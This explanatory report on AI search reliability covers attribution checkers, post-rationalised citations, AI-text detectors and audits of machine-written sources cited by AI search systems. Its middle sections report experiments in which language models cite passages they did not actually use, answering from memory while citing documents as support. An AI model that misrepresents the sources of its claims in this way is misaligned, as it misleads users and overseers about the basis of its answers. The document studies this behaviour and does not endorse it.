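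Counting at this scale practically requires software, and the software may be wrong. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic measures of support with human judgments on several datasets. The measures ranged from simple counts of shared words to entailment models similar to, but not the same as, the one in ALCE. Each measure's score is how often it ranks a supported claim above an unsupported one, so a perfect measure scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

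No measure scored close to the best on all four main datasets. One entailment model scored highest on short factual claims (0.90) but only 0.53, barely better than guessing, on a set of long answers. BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are rather than whether one implies the other, scored highest on those long answers (0.91). Answer length can't be the whole explanation, because the same entailment model also scored highest on a different set of long answers. The evidence in that set was much shorter, which may have helped.

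The researchers tested whether evaluators could avoid this by choosing the measure that does best on average. They picked a measure using three datasets and applied it to the fourth, where it scored on average 0.17 below the best choice for that dataset. MiniCheck, a checker built for this job, was the most dependable of the eight but wasn't the best on every dataset. The audit didn't test whether a bad measure would also rank whole search systems in the wrong order, which could happen less often because errors on single claims may cancel out.

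Using a language model as the judge helped. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 across the four datasets, and its scores did not drop sharply on long answers, but it cost roughly a hundred times as much and returned no usable score for 15% of the items. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled the same 160 items, their agreement was 0.83 with each other and about 0.47 with the human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A second model's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the first one judged correctly.

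A published support rate is only as reliable as its checker, so the checker needs testing against human judgments on the same kind of answer.

### Support without influence

Even a perfect measure of support would miss post-rationalised citations, which a model attaches to claims it has made from memory. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues tested Command R+ for such citations. Cohere trained this 104-billion-parameter model to answer from documents and cite them. The researchers gave it real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a passage that gave no evidence for the claim. Then they asked the question again and recorded whether the model cited the altered passage. It did so in 12% of cases when the passage was random,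 57% when the passage was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues' experiment shows that Command R+ often cited a passage because it contained a matching phrase, whether or not it contained any evidence. They conclude that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The 57% is how often a planted phrase led to a citation under conditions meant to provoke one, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The passage with the real evidence also generally stayed in the model's input, so the model could have taken its answer from there and then cited a second passage that contained the same words.

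A later reproduction with better controls found a much lower rate. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control they considered necessary and found about one unfaithful citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. They also compared an ordinary model with three search agents trained from it using reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward for each correct final answer. The agents post-rationalised about as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more. This isn't surprising, because a correct answer from memory earns the same reward as one from a page.

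### Changing a fact and asking again

If a model takes a date from a page, changing the date on the page should change the answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, turned this idea into an experiment. It works as follows:

1. The model receives a question and five passages, and writes an answer with citations.
2. Software finds a value, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It skips values that also appear in the question, because the model could copy them from there.
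3. The software replaces the value with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers the same question from the altered passages.
5. If the new answer gives the false value, the researchers count the claim as coming from the passages. If it repeats the original value, which the passages no longer contain, they count the claim as coming from memory. They discard most other cases.

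One question asked who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, a 1977 film. After the researchers changed the year to 1952 in the passages, the model still dated the film to 1977 from memory, yet cited three of the passages. Another question asked when the first iPhone was made, and the altered passages gave the year as 1967. The model answered, again with citations, that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, which is absurd but did come from the passages.

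Abbas and colleagues ran the test on six open models, using 800 questions for each. In the main version, the false year was 18 to 40 years from the true one. They repeated the test on two of the models with smaller and larger changes.

| Model | Parameters | Changed by 2–5 years | Changed by 18–40 years | Changed by 120–200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | not tested | 1.2% | not tested |
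| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | not tested | 6.5% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | not tested | 8.3% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 4.6% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 8.5% | 13.3% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | not tested | 15.7% | not tested |

The percentages are the share of citable claims that came from memory, counting only claims the test could decide. They range from 1.2% to 15.7% in the main version. Larger Qwen models relied on memory more, although the differences among the three largest are within the margin of error. Model family mattered at least as much as size, since Llama's rate was nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

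The rate also depends strongly on how far the researchers moved the date. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was more than three times as high with the largest changes as with the smallest. It is sensible for a model to ignore a page that dates a modern film to the 19th century, so we learn little from that about where the model would get an ordinary date. The smallest changes mostly avoid this problem, so 4.6% and 8.5% are probably the best estimates for the two models with figures for those changes.

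Other details of the set-up also affected the rate. Early versions of the test changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the model the true year. Correcting this cut the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model's rate rose from 5.4% with no example answers in the prompt to 12.6% with four.

In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave the false date from the passages but added that the date looked wrong, which the researchers hadn't planned for. Abbas and colleagues count these claims as coming from the passages, which is reasonable because the answer did report what the passages said. Excluding these claims would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

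The test may also miss some use of memory. When a model gives the false date, this shows that the passage can override its memory, but not that the passage produced the first answer, since either could have supplied the original date. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, and it still followed the altered passage for 191 of those. There may be no clear answer to whether those first answers came from memory or from the passage.

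The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as they did for claims taken from the passages, so readers couldn't use the citations to tell which claims came from memory.

### Why entailment checkers did no better than chance

Abbas and colleagues then tried to find the memory claims by running four entailment checkers on all six models. The results were indistinguishable from guessing, with an average score of 0.53 on the scale where guessing scores 0.5. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so a test for agreement will always pass.

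That argument is right about ordinary answers, but in this experiment the checkers read the altered passages, which no longer contained the value that the model gave from memory. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the passages cited for its 35 memory claims contained the value in the claim. A careful reader would have seen a different year on the page and rejected the citation. The checkers instead gave these claims slightly higher scores on average than the claims that matched the passages. So the experiment found that the checkers overlook a wrong date, which is a failure to measure support and more basic than a failure to measure faithfulness.

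The researchers got better results, with an average score of 0.79, by comparing the probability the model gave the disputed value with and without the passages. At best, though, only 45% of the claims this method flagged had come from memory. It mainly picks out facts the model could have produced without the passages, and models often follow the page on those anyway, as the 191 claims show.

### What happens inside the model

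van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, approached the question from the inside, by looking for the parts of Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter version that decide whether to add a citation. They gave the model pairs of prompts with the same question. One prompt contained a document with the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other contained an irrelevant document. Then they copied internal signals from one run into the other, a few at a time, and measured whether the model became more or less likely to begin a citation after its answer. If copying a signal changes the model's choice, that signal helps to cause it.

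The decision to cite seemed to start with matching names. An early layer of the model carried a signal that "Uganda" appeared in the document to the place where "Uganda" appeared in the question. Copying the signal there from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. Many components in the middle layers added to the effect, and later layers made the citation more likely. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences, though one might expect it to be if the model cited a document because it had used the document to answer.

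van Dort and Heuss also changed the model's behaviour by adjusting the components they had found. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening them removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. This is good evidence that those components do control citing. The further suggestion that citing runs in parallel with answering is more tentative, because the researchers didn't trace how the model produces its answers and so can't say how much the two processes overlap.

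A habit of matching names would help explain why Command R+ cited passages whose only connection to the answer was a pasted phrase. But the two experiments used different models, and the Llama experiment mostly gave the model one short document at a time.

### How far the results extend to commercial systems

The largest model in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues had 14 billion parameters, and the leading commercial systems are far more capable. The larger Qwen models relied more on memory, but the largest also flagged false dates much more often, so it is hard to predict what a frontier model would do. Commercial systems also retrieve many more pages than they cite. In the conversations recorded in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages its searches returned and Grok cited 1.8%. A claim in their answers might come from the cited page,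 from memory, or from a retrieved page that the answer doesn't cite.

Abbas and colleagues left out closed models because their method uses word probabilities, which those models don't provide. But they need the probabilities only to try to detect claims made from memory. The substitution just requires a second answer, so researchers could run it on a commercial model by supplying the passages themselves. This wouldn't test the product's own search and ranking, but it would give a first estimate of how often the strongest models cite pages they didn't need.

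## How much of what AI systems cite is machine written?

Tests of support and faithfulness compare an answer with the page it cites, but they don't show whether a machine wrote that page. Most people can't recognise machine-written pages, so researchers use software to count them. For ChatGPT alone, published figures range from 7% to 43% of cited sources. Much of that range probably comes from differences in which questions the researchers asked and what they counted, and some comes from errors in the software.

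### How AI-text detectors work

An AI-text detector estimates from wording alone whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram and GPTZero, the commercial detectors behind many of the figures below, are neural networks trained to classify texts using large numbers of examples labeled as human or machine-written. GPTZero returns percentages for human text, AI text and a mixture, which add up to 100. Pangram puts each text in a category, from "Unlikely AI" to "Highly Likely AI", with a confidence score.

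Other detectors need no labelled examples. A language model builds a text by repeatedly choosing a probable next word, so a second language model will usually find the result unsurprising. The difficulty is that an article on an odd subject surprises a model whoever wrote it. Binoculars, a free detector, corrects for this with two similar models, A and B:

score = A's average surprise at the actual words ÷ A's average surprise at the words B would have predicted

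Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability that model A gives a word. Machine-written text tends to score low because its words are about as predictable as another model's guesses would be. People choose less predictable words, which raises the score. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used a cut-off of 0.902 for single pages in part of its analysis and counted pages with lower scores as machine-written.

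Detectors work badly on short texts. In one test that He and Govindan cite, Binoculars missed 4% of machine-written texts of roughly 190 words and 20% of those half as long, so its result for a brief product description is weak evidence. Detectors can also mistake very familiar human text for machine writing. A system built by He and Govindan, which uses Binoculars, flagged a website that hosts the Bible, probably because the Bible appears so often in training data that models can predict its wording.

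### How often detectors are wrong

A detector can flag a human page (a false positive) or miss a machine-written one (a false negative). In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the growth agency Graphite measured both errors for three commercial detectors. To measure false positives, it used 15,700 articles dated between January 2020 and ChatGPT's release in November 2022. To measure false negatives, it had three models write 2,000 articles each from short summaries of older articles.

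| Detector | Human articles flagged | GPT-5 articles missed | Gemini 3.1 Pro articles missed | Claude Opus 4.6 articles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1.8% | 0.35% | 3.5% | 0.35% |
| Copyleaks | 1.8% | 0.4% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| GPTZero | 1.4% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The figures for human articles are probably too high. Graphite took the articles from a web archive made in March 2026, so a publisher could have rewritten a 2021 article with a language model and kept the old date. He and Govindan avoided this problem by testing Pangram on 660 pages archived in 2014, and it flagged none of them. That result would be extremely unlikely if Pangram wrongly flagged 1.8% of such pages. It fits a rate below about 0.5%, at least for pages with plenty of prose. The companies themselves report a rate of about 1 in 10,000, but confirming that would take a far larger test.

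The figures for missed articles are probably too low for real web pages, because each article in that test came straight from a model with no human editing. In *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), the detectors Pangram and GPTZero both correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts newly generated by recent models. But Pangram missed 33 (31.4%) and GPTZero missed 32 of 105 recent articles from seven websites that, according to journalists, published "AI slop", or low-quality machine-written text.

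Those two miss rates assume that a model wrote all 105 articles. Allaham and Diakopoulos call this a reasonable assumption but couldn't verify it, and a site full of machine-written text may still carry a news agency story or an older article by a person. The overlap between the detectors gives another estimate of Pangram's miss rate. GPTZero flagged 73 articles, and Pangram flagged 63 (86%) of those. If the 73 are typical of the machine-written articles, Pangram misses about 14%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because text that is hard for one detector is likely to be hard for the other.

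Free detectors have a more serious problem with new models. In 2025, He and Govindan's system recognised nearly all the websites they made with an AI tool from the company Wix. The pages had a median Binoculars score of 0.86. After Wix overhauled the tool in September 2026, the median rose to 0.97, which is typical of human text, and the system missed all 67 new sites. It also missed every site they made with GPT-5.5, two GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. Pangram correctly classified all 660 new Wix pages they gave it, but using it on 100,000 websites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Academics doing large surveys therefore have a strong incentive to use Binoculars, even though it misses more.

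### What a positive result on one page means

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the pages it flags if machine-written pages are rare. The table shows the chance that a flagged page is machine-written, assuming the detector catches 98.6% of such pages, Pangram's average in Graphite's test. The columns use three false positive rates: Graphite's measurement, the rough upper limit from the 2014 pages, and the companies' own figure.

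| Share of pages that are machine-written | 1.8% of human pages flagged | 0.5% flagged | 0.01% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 67% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 86% | 96% | over 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 99% | over 99% |

In the top left cell, 10,000 pages would include 100 machine-written ones, and the detector would flag about 99 of those and 178 human-written pages. A flag on a page from a university or government site therefore deserves more doubt than one on a new lifestyle blog, unless the detector is as accurate as its makers report.

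Testing several pages from a site is much more accurate than testing one. He and Govindan scored 15 pages from each website and classified the site from the spread of the scores. Their system wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites and missed 1.5% of machine-written ones. With a single page per site, it wrongly flagged 0.70% and missed 15.2%. The method works only if the same author or model produced most of the site, so it is little help in judging one post on a site such as Reddit.

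### How much of the web is machine-written

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (August 2026), Pew Research Center ran almost half a million English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, through a detector called Open Pangram. In the latest sample, from July 2026, 10% of 10,000 pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. Both figures include pages that a person wrote and a model substantially edited, as well as machine-written pages.

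Pew's earlier samples show roughly how many of the flags are false alarms, because few people were publishing text by language models before ChatGPT.

| Type of address | Flagged, January 2022 | Flagged, January 2026 | Pages sampled, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% | 41,116 |
| .org | 0.7% | 4.6% | 6,363 |
| .edu | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1,571 |
| .gov | 0.4% | 0.8% | 669 |

The rise on .com and .org pages is far too large to be explained by false alarms. Only five of the .gov pages in the 2026 sample (0.8%) were flagged, and at the 2022 rate two or three would have been flagged by mistake. The data suggest that machine-written text is rare on US government sites, but they can't establish that.

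Graphite's headline figure is much higher. Graphite classified 55,400 English articles from the same archive with Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks and averaged the results. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, 36% of newly published articles were mostly machine-written. The share reached 48% after two years and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Pew counted pages of every kind, most of them old, and its figure of over a third covers everything published since late 2022. Graphite counted only articles, which companies often commission to attract visitors from search engines, and its 50% is for the most recent ones. Pew's share could also keep rising after Graphite's levelled off, because if half of all new articles are machine-written, the share on the web as a whole will grow every year until it nears half.

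It is less clear why the share of articles that Graphite classed as machine written stopped growing. Graphite suggests that publishers found such articles did badly in search. Detectors may also miss more machine-written text now, because models are newer or people edit the text more. Graphite's test makes the newer-model explanation less likely for the three models it tried, but it didn't include edited articles.

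In He and Govindan's survey of whole websites, the share of mostly machine-written sites rose from 2.0% of those that first appeared in late 2022 to 25.0% of those from early 2025, then fell to 20.9% of those from the first half of 2026. They suspect the share fell because their detector, Binoculars, misses text from newer models, and the Wix result makes this quite plausible. They treat their figures as lower bounds.

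Many of these sites have old web addresses. Of the 2,470 mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan found in Bing's results for how-to questions, about two thirds had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Some belonged to people who had taken over an abandoned address. CGS.org, for example, was the website of the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Other sites had switched from human writers to language models, including one whose car maintenance guides each began with a stray formatting code that these models often produce. An old web address is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the page.

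### Counts of AI content farms

An AI content farm publishes large amounts of machine-written text without saying so, usually for advertising income or propaganda. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, had identified 3,006 of them by March 2026. It applies three criteria:

1. AI produces a substantial portion of the site's content, according to Pangram.
2. The site does not clearly disclose this.
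3. An average reader would assume that human writers or journalists produced the content.

NewsGuard's analysts then review the results and remove false positives. The second and third criteria exclude openly automated sites, even if a model writes all of their text, so the count measures deception as well as authorship. One of the sites, "News 24", reported in October 2025 that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of Bad Bunny for the halftime show, although Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl.

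NewsGuard's count of AI-generated news sites has grown very quickly. It was 49 in April 2023 (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *The rise of AI generated news websites*) and 1,121 in November 2024 (O'Connor 2024, *Watch Out*). Part of the growth comes from better tools, because in 2023 NewsGuard's analysts searched for phrases that chatbots often produce, and now they have a detector. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's public tracker by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, listed 3,006 sites when it was last updated on 17 March 2026. NewsGuard was then finding 300 to 500 new sites a month. At that rate, the total would be between about 5,600 and 7,400 by early December.

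A count like this depends heavily on how hard people look. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) is an interview with Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist who has identified more than 15,000 such sites in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total. Fewer than 300 operators run most of them. NewsGuard's figure is best read as the number of sites it has confirmed, and the real total is probably several times higher.

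The sites that belong on any list also change. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes Brown Brothers Media, which bought struggling news sites and filled them with machine-written articles. The company stopped publishing, at least temporarily, in September 2026 after an investigation by the magazine *Futurism*. A reader who knew one of those sites before the sale could easily have trusted it afterwards.

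Neither the share of new articles that are machine written nor the number of content farms measures how often AI search systems cite machine-written pages, because many web pages have almost no readers and never appear near the top of any search.

### An audit of four systems

Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions to four AI search systems, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and counted the machine-written pages among the sources cited in the answers. They used the systems' public web pages, as readers do. The 257 questions on health and 175 on politics came from a public record of people using AI search. The 280 on the environment came from users of a climate chatbot, mostly in France. The researchers removed questions about the affairs of countries other than the US, so the sample mainly suits US readers.

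The four systems cited 26,266 different sources. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, or 73%. Most of the rest were PDFs, videos, images or pages that software couldn't open. Pangram labeled 3,056 of the readable sources, or 16%, "Likely AI" or "Highly Likely AI". The researchers left out another 283 labeled "Possibly AI", because that label could mean either joint authorship or uncertainty.

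The rates differed widely between systems, but the published figures don't all use the same denominator. ChatGPT's 7.3% is a share of all the sources it cited, including those the researchers couldn't read, while the overall 16% is a share of readable sources. The last column below gives the rate for each of the four systems as a share of all cited sources.

| System | Sources flagged | All sources cited | Published rate | Rate among all sources cited |
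|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1,614 | 6,007 | 27.8% | 26.9% |
| Gemini | 782 | 5,168 | 14.7% | 15.1% |
| Perplexity | 472 | 5,636 | 9.4% | 8.4% |
| ChatGPT | 765 | 10,453 | 7.3% | 7.3% |

The order stays the same, and Copilot's rate is still more than three times ChatGPT's. But this basis counts every unreadable source as human-written, so all the rates are too low. If the share of ChatGPT's sources that could be read was the same as for the whole set, its rate among readable sources would be about 10%. The overall rate comparable to ChatGPT's 7.3% is 11.6%, calculated on the same basis as the last column.

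Copilot may cite more machine-written pages because it relies on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. For 44% of He and Govindan's how-to questions, at least one of Bing's top ten results came from a mostly machine-written site, and Bing ranked such sites only slightly lower than others. But Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* found fewer machine-written articles near the top of Google's results, with 14% of the articles on the first two pages and 7% of those in first place. The two studies used different detectors and questions, so this is only a partial explanation, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

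Health questions had the highest share of cited sources flagged as machine written, at 16.3%, followed by the environment at 13.3% and politics at 11%. This is worrying because readers may act on medical answers and find them hard to judge.

Almost all the flagged sources came from sites that the systems rarely cited. The 25 most-cited websites, led by Wikipedia and a US government library of medical papers, received 24% of all citations but had 3% of the flagged sources. A small group of volunteers monitoring the most popular sites, as suggested earlier, would therefore see very few of the machine-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos also looked for a statement about AI on 200 of the flagged pages and found none, so readers can't count on such pages to disclose their origin.

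Blocking whole websites would also be a clumsy remedy. About 28% of the sites with readable pages had at least one flagged source, and two thirds of those had exactly one. They included the *Times of India*, Reddit and the medical library. The library is an archive of journal articles, so a flag there probably means that researchers, not the government, wrote with a model. At the other extreme, factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", had 28 flagged sources.

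### Correcting the 16% for missed pages

A detector that misses machine-written pages will make them look rarer than they are. If we know its error rates, we can correct the result:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − share of machine-written pages missed − false positive rate)

Pangram flagged 16% of the readable sources. If it misses 31.4% of machine-written pages, as it did in the test on the slop sites, and almost never flags a human-written page, the true share of machine-written sources is about 23% (0.16 ÷ 0.686). Of every 100 readable sources, Pangram would flag 16 and miss about 7.3, so each of the 84 unflagged sources would still have about a 9% chance of being machine-written.

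The answer depends on the assumption that a model wrote all 105 articles in the slop-site test, and on how mixed text is counted. In that test, Allaham and Diakopoulos counted as AI 14 of the 17 articles that Pangram labelled "Mixed", whereas in the audit they dropped the most doubtful of the in-between results. The table gives the answer under other assumptions.

| Basis for Pangram's error rates | Machine-written pages missed | Human pages flagged | Implied true share |
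|---|---|---|---|
| Slop-site test, assuming a model wrote every article | 31.4% | 0% | 23% |
| The same test, with every "Mixed" result counted as a miss | 44.8% | 0% | 29% |
| Overlap between Pangram and GPTZero | 13.7% | 0% | 19% |
| Graphite's test on unedited articles | 1.4% | 1.8% | 15% |

The last row is probably too low, because real publishers edit their text and some try to disguise it. The second row is probably too high, because it counts all 17 "Mixed" articles as misses even though the audit kept sources that Pangram labelled "Likely AI". A reasonable estimate is that about a fifth of the readable sources in this audit are machine written. The correction doesn't cover the 27% of sources that the researchers couldn't read, where the share could be higher or lower.

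### Why Graphite's figures for ChatGPT are so much higher

Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* examined the sources ChatGPT cited for about a thousand questions. GPTZero flagged 38.9% of them as machine written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June, roughly six times the rate Allaham and Diakopoulos reported for ChatGPT.

The choice of questions is probably the biggest reason for this. About 84% of Graphite's ChatGPT questions asked for comparisons of products, brands, businesses or places, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. Marketers publish many articles to influence these answers. In January, GPTZero flagged 41.1% of the sources for such questions and 20.6% of those for general questions, such as how to improve a personal brand. By June the figures were 45.8% and 27.5%. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked about politics, health and the environment, subjects on which government agencies and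 scientific journals publish a lot.

The type of question also affects which kinds of site a system cites. In a separate part of their study of US home internet service, Chen and Koudas found that 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the internet providers' own websites, while 83% of Gemini's went to third-party sites. ChatGPT cited 2 pages per answer there, compared with almost 15 in the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos. A general figure for ChatGPT's citations therefore means very little unless the questions resemble the ones people ask.

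The denominator accounts for a smaller part of the gap, since ChatGPT's 7.3% would be closer to 10% without the unreadable sources. Mixed text accounts for some more. Graphite counted everything GPTZero labelled "Mixed" as AI, whereas Allaham and Diakopoulos excluded Pangram's "Possibly AI" group. In Graphite's sample of web articles, GPTZero labelled 6.4% as mixed. If the share was similar among ChatGPT's sources, excluding mixed text would lower the January figure from 38.9% to about 32%. Neither choice is obviously right, since many articles are no longer purely the work of people or of AI, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

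The choice of detector probably matters less. GPTZero and Pangram gave similar results on the slop sites, and their averages in Graphite's test of unedited articles differed by less than two percentage points. But they disagreed on 19 of the 105 slop-site articles, so two studies could find the same overall rate while flagging different pages.

The rise Graphite measured from January to June is better evidence of change, because the agency used the same questions, detector and rules both times. The share rose for both types of question. Comparing the 2026 results with Graphite's 2025 study is much less reliable, because the earlier study used a different detector (Surfer), counted only articles, and drew its questions evenly from ten subjects. It found that 18% of the articles ChatGPT cited were machine-written. Some of the increase from 18% to 38.9% may be real, but nobody can tell how much.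 Graphite's 2026 report on new articles still cites the earlier study for the claim that machine-written articles "largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT", which is hard to reconcile with 42.7%.

### Does AI search favour machine-written pages?

In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews cited machine-written documents more often than human-written ones, even among documents with similar search ranks. They used real search queries on subjects where bad information can seriously harm people, which the search industry calls "Your Money or Your Life". They compared documents by rank because a high share of machine-written citations could simply reflect what is on the web for a given subject.

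The difference came mainly from citations to pages outside the search results that the researchers had retrieved. These pages have no rank to control for, so this part of the result could reflect either a preference for machine-written text or differences in how Google found the pages. The study is also observational. Machine-written pages may be newer or answer the question more directly in the first paragraph, and a system could favour them for those reasons. Experiments that vary the author while holding the content fixed can test whether models prefer their own text, but they don't measure how many machine-written pages the models cite.

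### Who produces the figures

Many of these numbers come from companies with something to sell. Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks sell AI-text detectors, and they gain customers when people believe that machine-written text is common and that their software can find it. NewsGuard built its list of content farms with Pangram and licenses the list to advertisers who want to keep their ads off such sites. Graphite advises companies on how to appear in search results and AI answers, and the detector companies let it use their products for its study. Jonathan Gillham, who co-wrote the study of AI Overviews, founded a company that sells an AI-text detector.

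These interests don't make the figures wrong, and they don't all favour the same result. A marketing agency can profit from finding that machine-written articles do badly in search, which helps it sell its more expensive services, and also from finding that such articles are everywhere. Pew and the two university teams have less at stake, and their results agree with the companies' on the main point, that machine-written pages have become common. But Pew and Allaham and Diakopoulos both used detectors with the Pangram name, so their results aren't fully independent of the industry.

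Being able to open the flagged pages would help outsiders judge whether they were machine written. He and Govindan have promised to release all their code and data. Graphite has published its detectors' results for each new article but withheld the web addresses to avoid identifying companies that may be publishing machine-written text. Other researchers can therefore repeat its calculations but can't check whether any particular result was right.

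## What is lost as evidence when the source is machine written?

Google's advice to check important information in more than one place works because separate sources rarely make the same mistake. Language models probably wrote about a fifth of the pages that AI systems cite on health, politics and the environment. The advice can fail for those pages because several of them may repeat one model's mistake, or because nobody may have observed or measured what any of them report.

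### What a second page adds

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of finding this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of finding it if the claim is false

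Suppose a reader thinks the main claim of an AI answer has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. She opens a page that would contain the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so her odds rise to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. If a second and a third page are just as good, and their writers each found out for themselves, the odds rise to 4 to 1 and then to 16 to 1, or a chance of about 94%.

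Multiplying the ratios like this is correct only if the pages are independent, which means that once we know whether the claim is true, we can learn nothing more about the content of one page by reading another. If the second and third pages are copies of the first, they are not independent, because they will contain the claim whether or not it is true. Their ratio is therefore 1, and the reader should stay at 50% no matter how many copies she finds.

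Real pages are often somewhere in between. If each page after the first has a chance *c* of being copied from an earlier one, and otherwise its writer found out independently, the likelihood ratio of each later page is (*c* + 0.8(1 − *c*)) ÷ (*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*)).

| Chance that a later page is a copy | Likelihood ratio of each later page | Chance the claim is true after three pages |
|---|---|---|
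| 0% | 4 | 94% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 82% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 69% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 53% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

Even a 50% chance of copying removes more than half of what the second and third pages would otherwise add.

A page that shares the answering model's error is worse still, because even the first such page adds almost nothing. The reader's 20% already takes the answer into account. If the same model wrote the page from memory, the page will probably repeat whatever the model answered. Say it would contain the claim 98% of the time if the claim were true and 95% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 1.03, so the chance that the claim is true rises from 20% to 20.5%. A page by another company's model may be slightly better evidence, but the companies train their models on much of the same web text, so their errors won't be fully independent.

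How the system chose the page also matters. Suppose ten independent pages discuss a claim, and each has a 20% chance of supporting it if it is false. The chance that at least one page supports the false claim is then 89%. If the system cites a page that agrees with its answer and leaves out the rest, the reader is only about 1.1 times as likely to see a supporting page when the claim is true as when it is false. Selection does much less damage when the sources are very reliable. If each page had only a one in a thousand chance of supporting a false claim, the chance that any of the ten did would be about 1%, so a supporting page would still be strong evidence. This problem affects human-written pages too, but it is a good reason not to treat a single link to an unknown site as confirmation.

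### Nobody behind the claim

The calculation assumed that each page had a likelihood ratio well above 1. A page can only have such a ratio if something connects it to the fact, such as a witness, a measurement or a document that someone read. The shop's article about velmora root has no such connection. The model would have produced the same blood pressure result whether or not the root worked, so the article's ratio is 1 even before anyone copies it.

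A named author usually has to answer for mistakes. A reporter who gets a drug dose wrong may have to publish a correction and explain the error to an editor, which is a reason to check the dose before publishing. A reader who doubts the figure can ask the reporter where it came from. If a content farm publishes the same dose under an invented name, nobody can say where it came from, because the model that generated it has no record of a source.

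Machine-written text can keep its value as evidence if a person checks it. For example, a pharmacist who checked a machine-written hospital leaflet would have to answer for a mistake in it. The reader needs to know whether someone checked the text, but the page often doesn't show this.

Without such information, people tend to judge by signs of expertise, such as technical terms and references, which language models produce easily. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* calls this "clinical language shielding" when it happens in medicine. It cites a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues, who put 3.4 million prompts to 20 language models and found that the models' safeguards couldn't reliably separate true claims from invented ones in familiar clinical language. An AI search system may therefore be no better than its readers at noticing that a well-written medical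 page has no human author.

### The case for ignoring authorship

A reader could accept all of this and still think authorship is the wrong thing to worry about. A claim is true or false regardless of who or what wrote it, and a machine-written page that summarises good sources can be better evidence than a careless page written by a person.

The same arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose a health agency's report would contain a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 4% of the time if it were false, a ratio of 20. A model summarises the report and gets the claim the wrong way round 5% of the time. The summary then contains the claim 77% of the time if it is true and 8.6% of the time if it is false, a ratio of about 9. That is more than twice as strong as any page in the first example, but the 5% error rate has cut the report's ratio by more than half. A reader who already has the report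 gains nothing from the summary.

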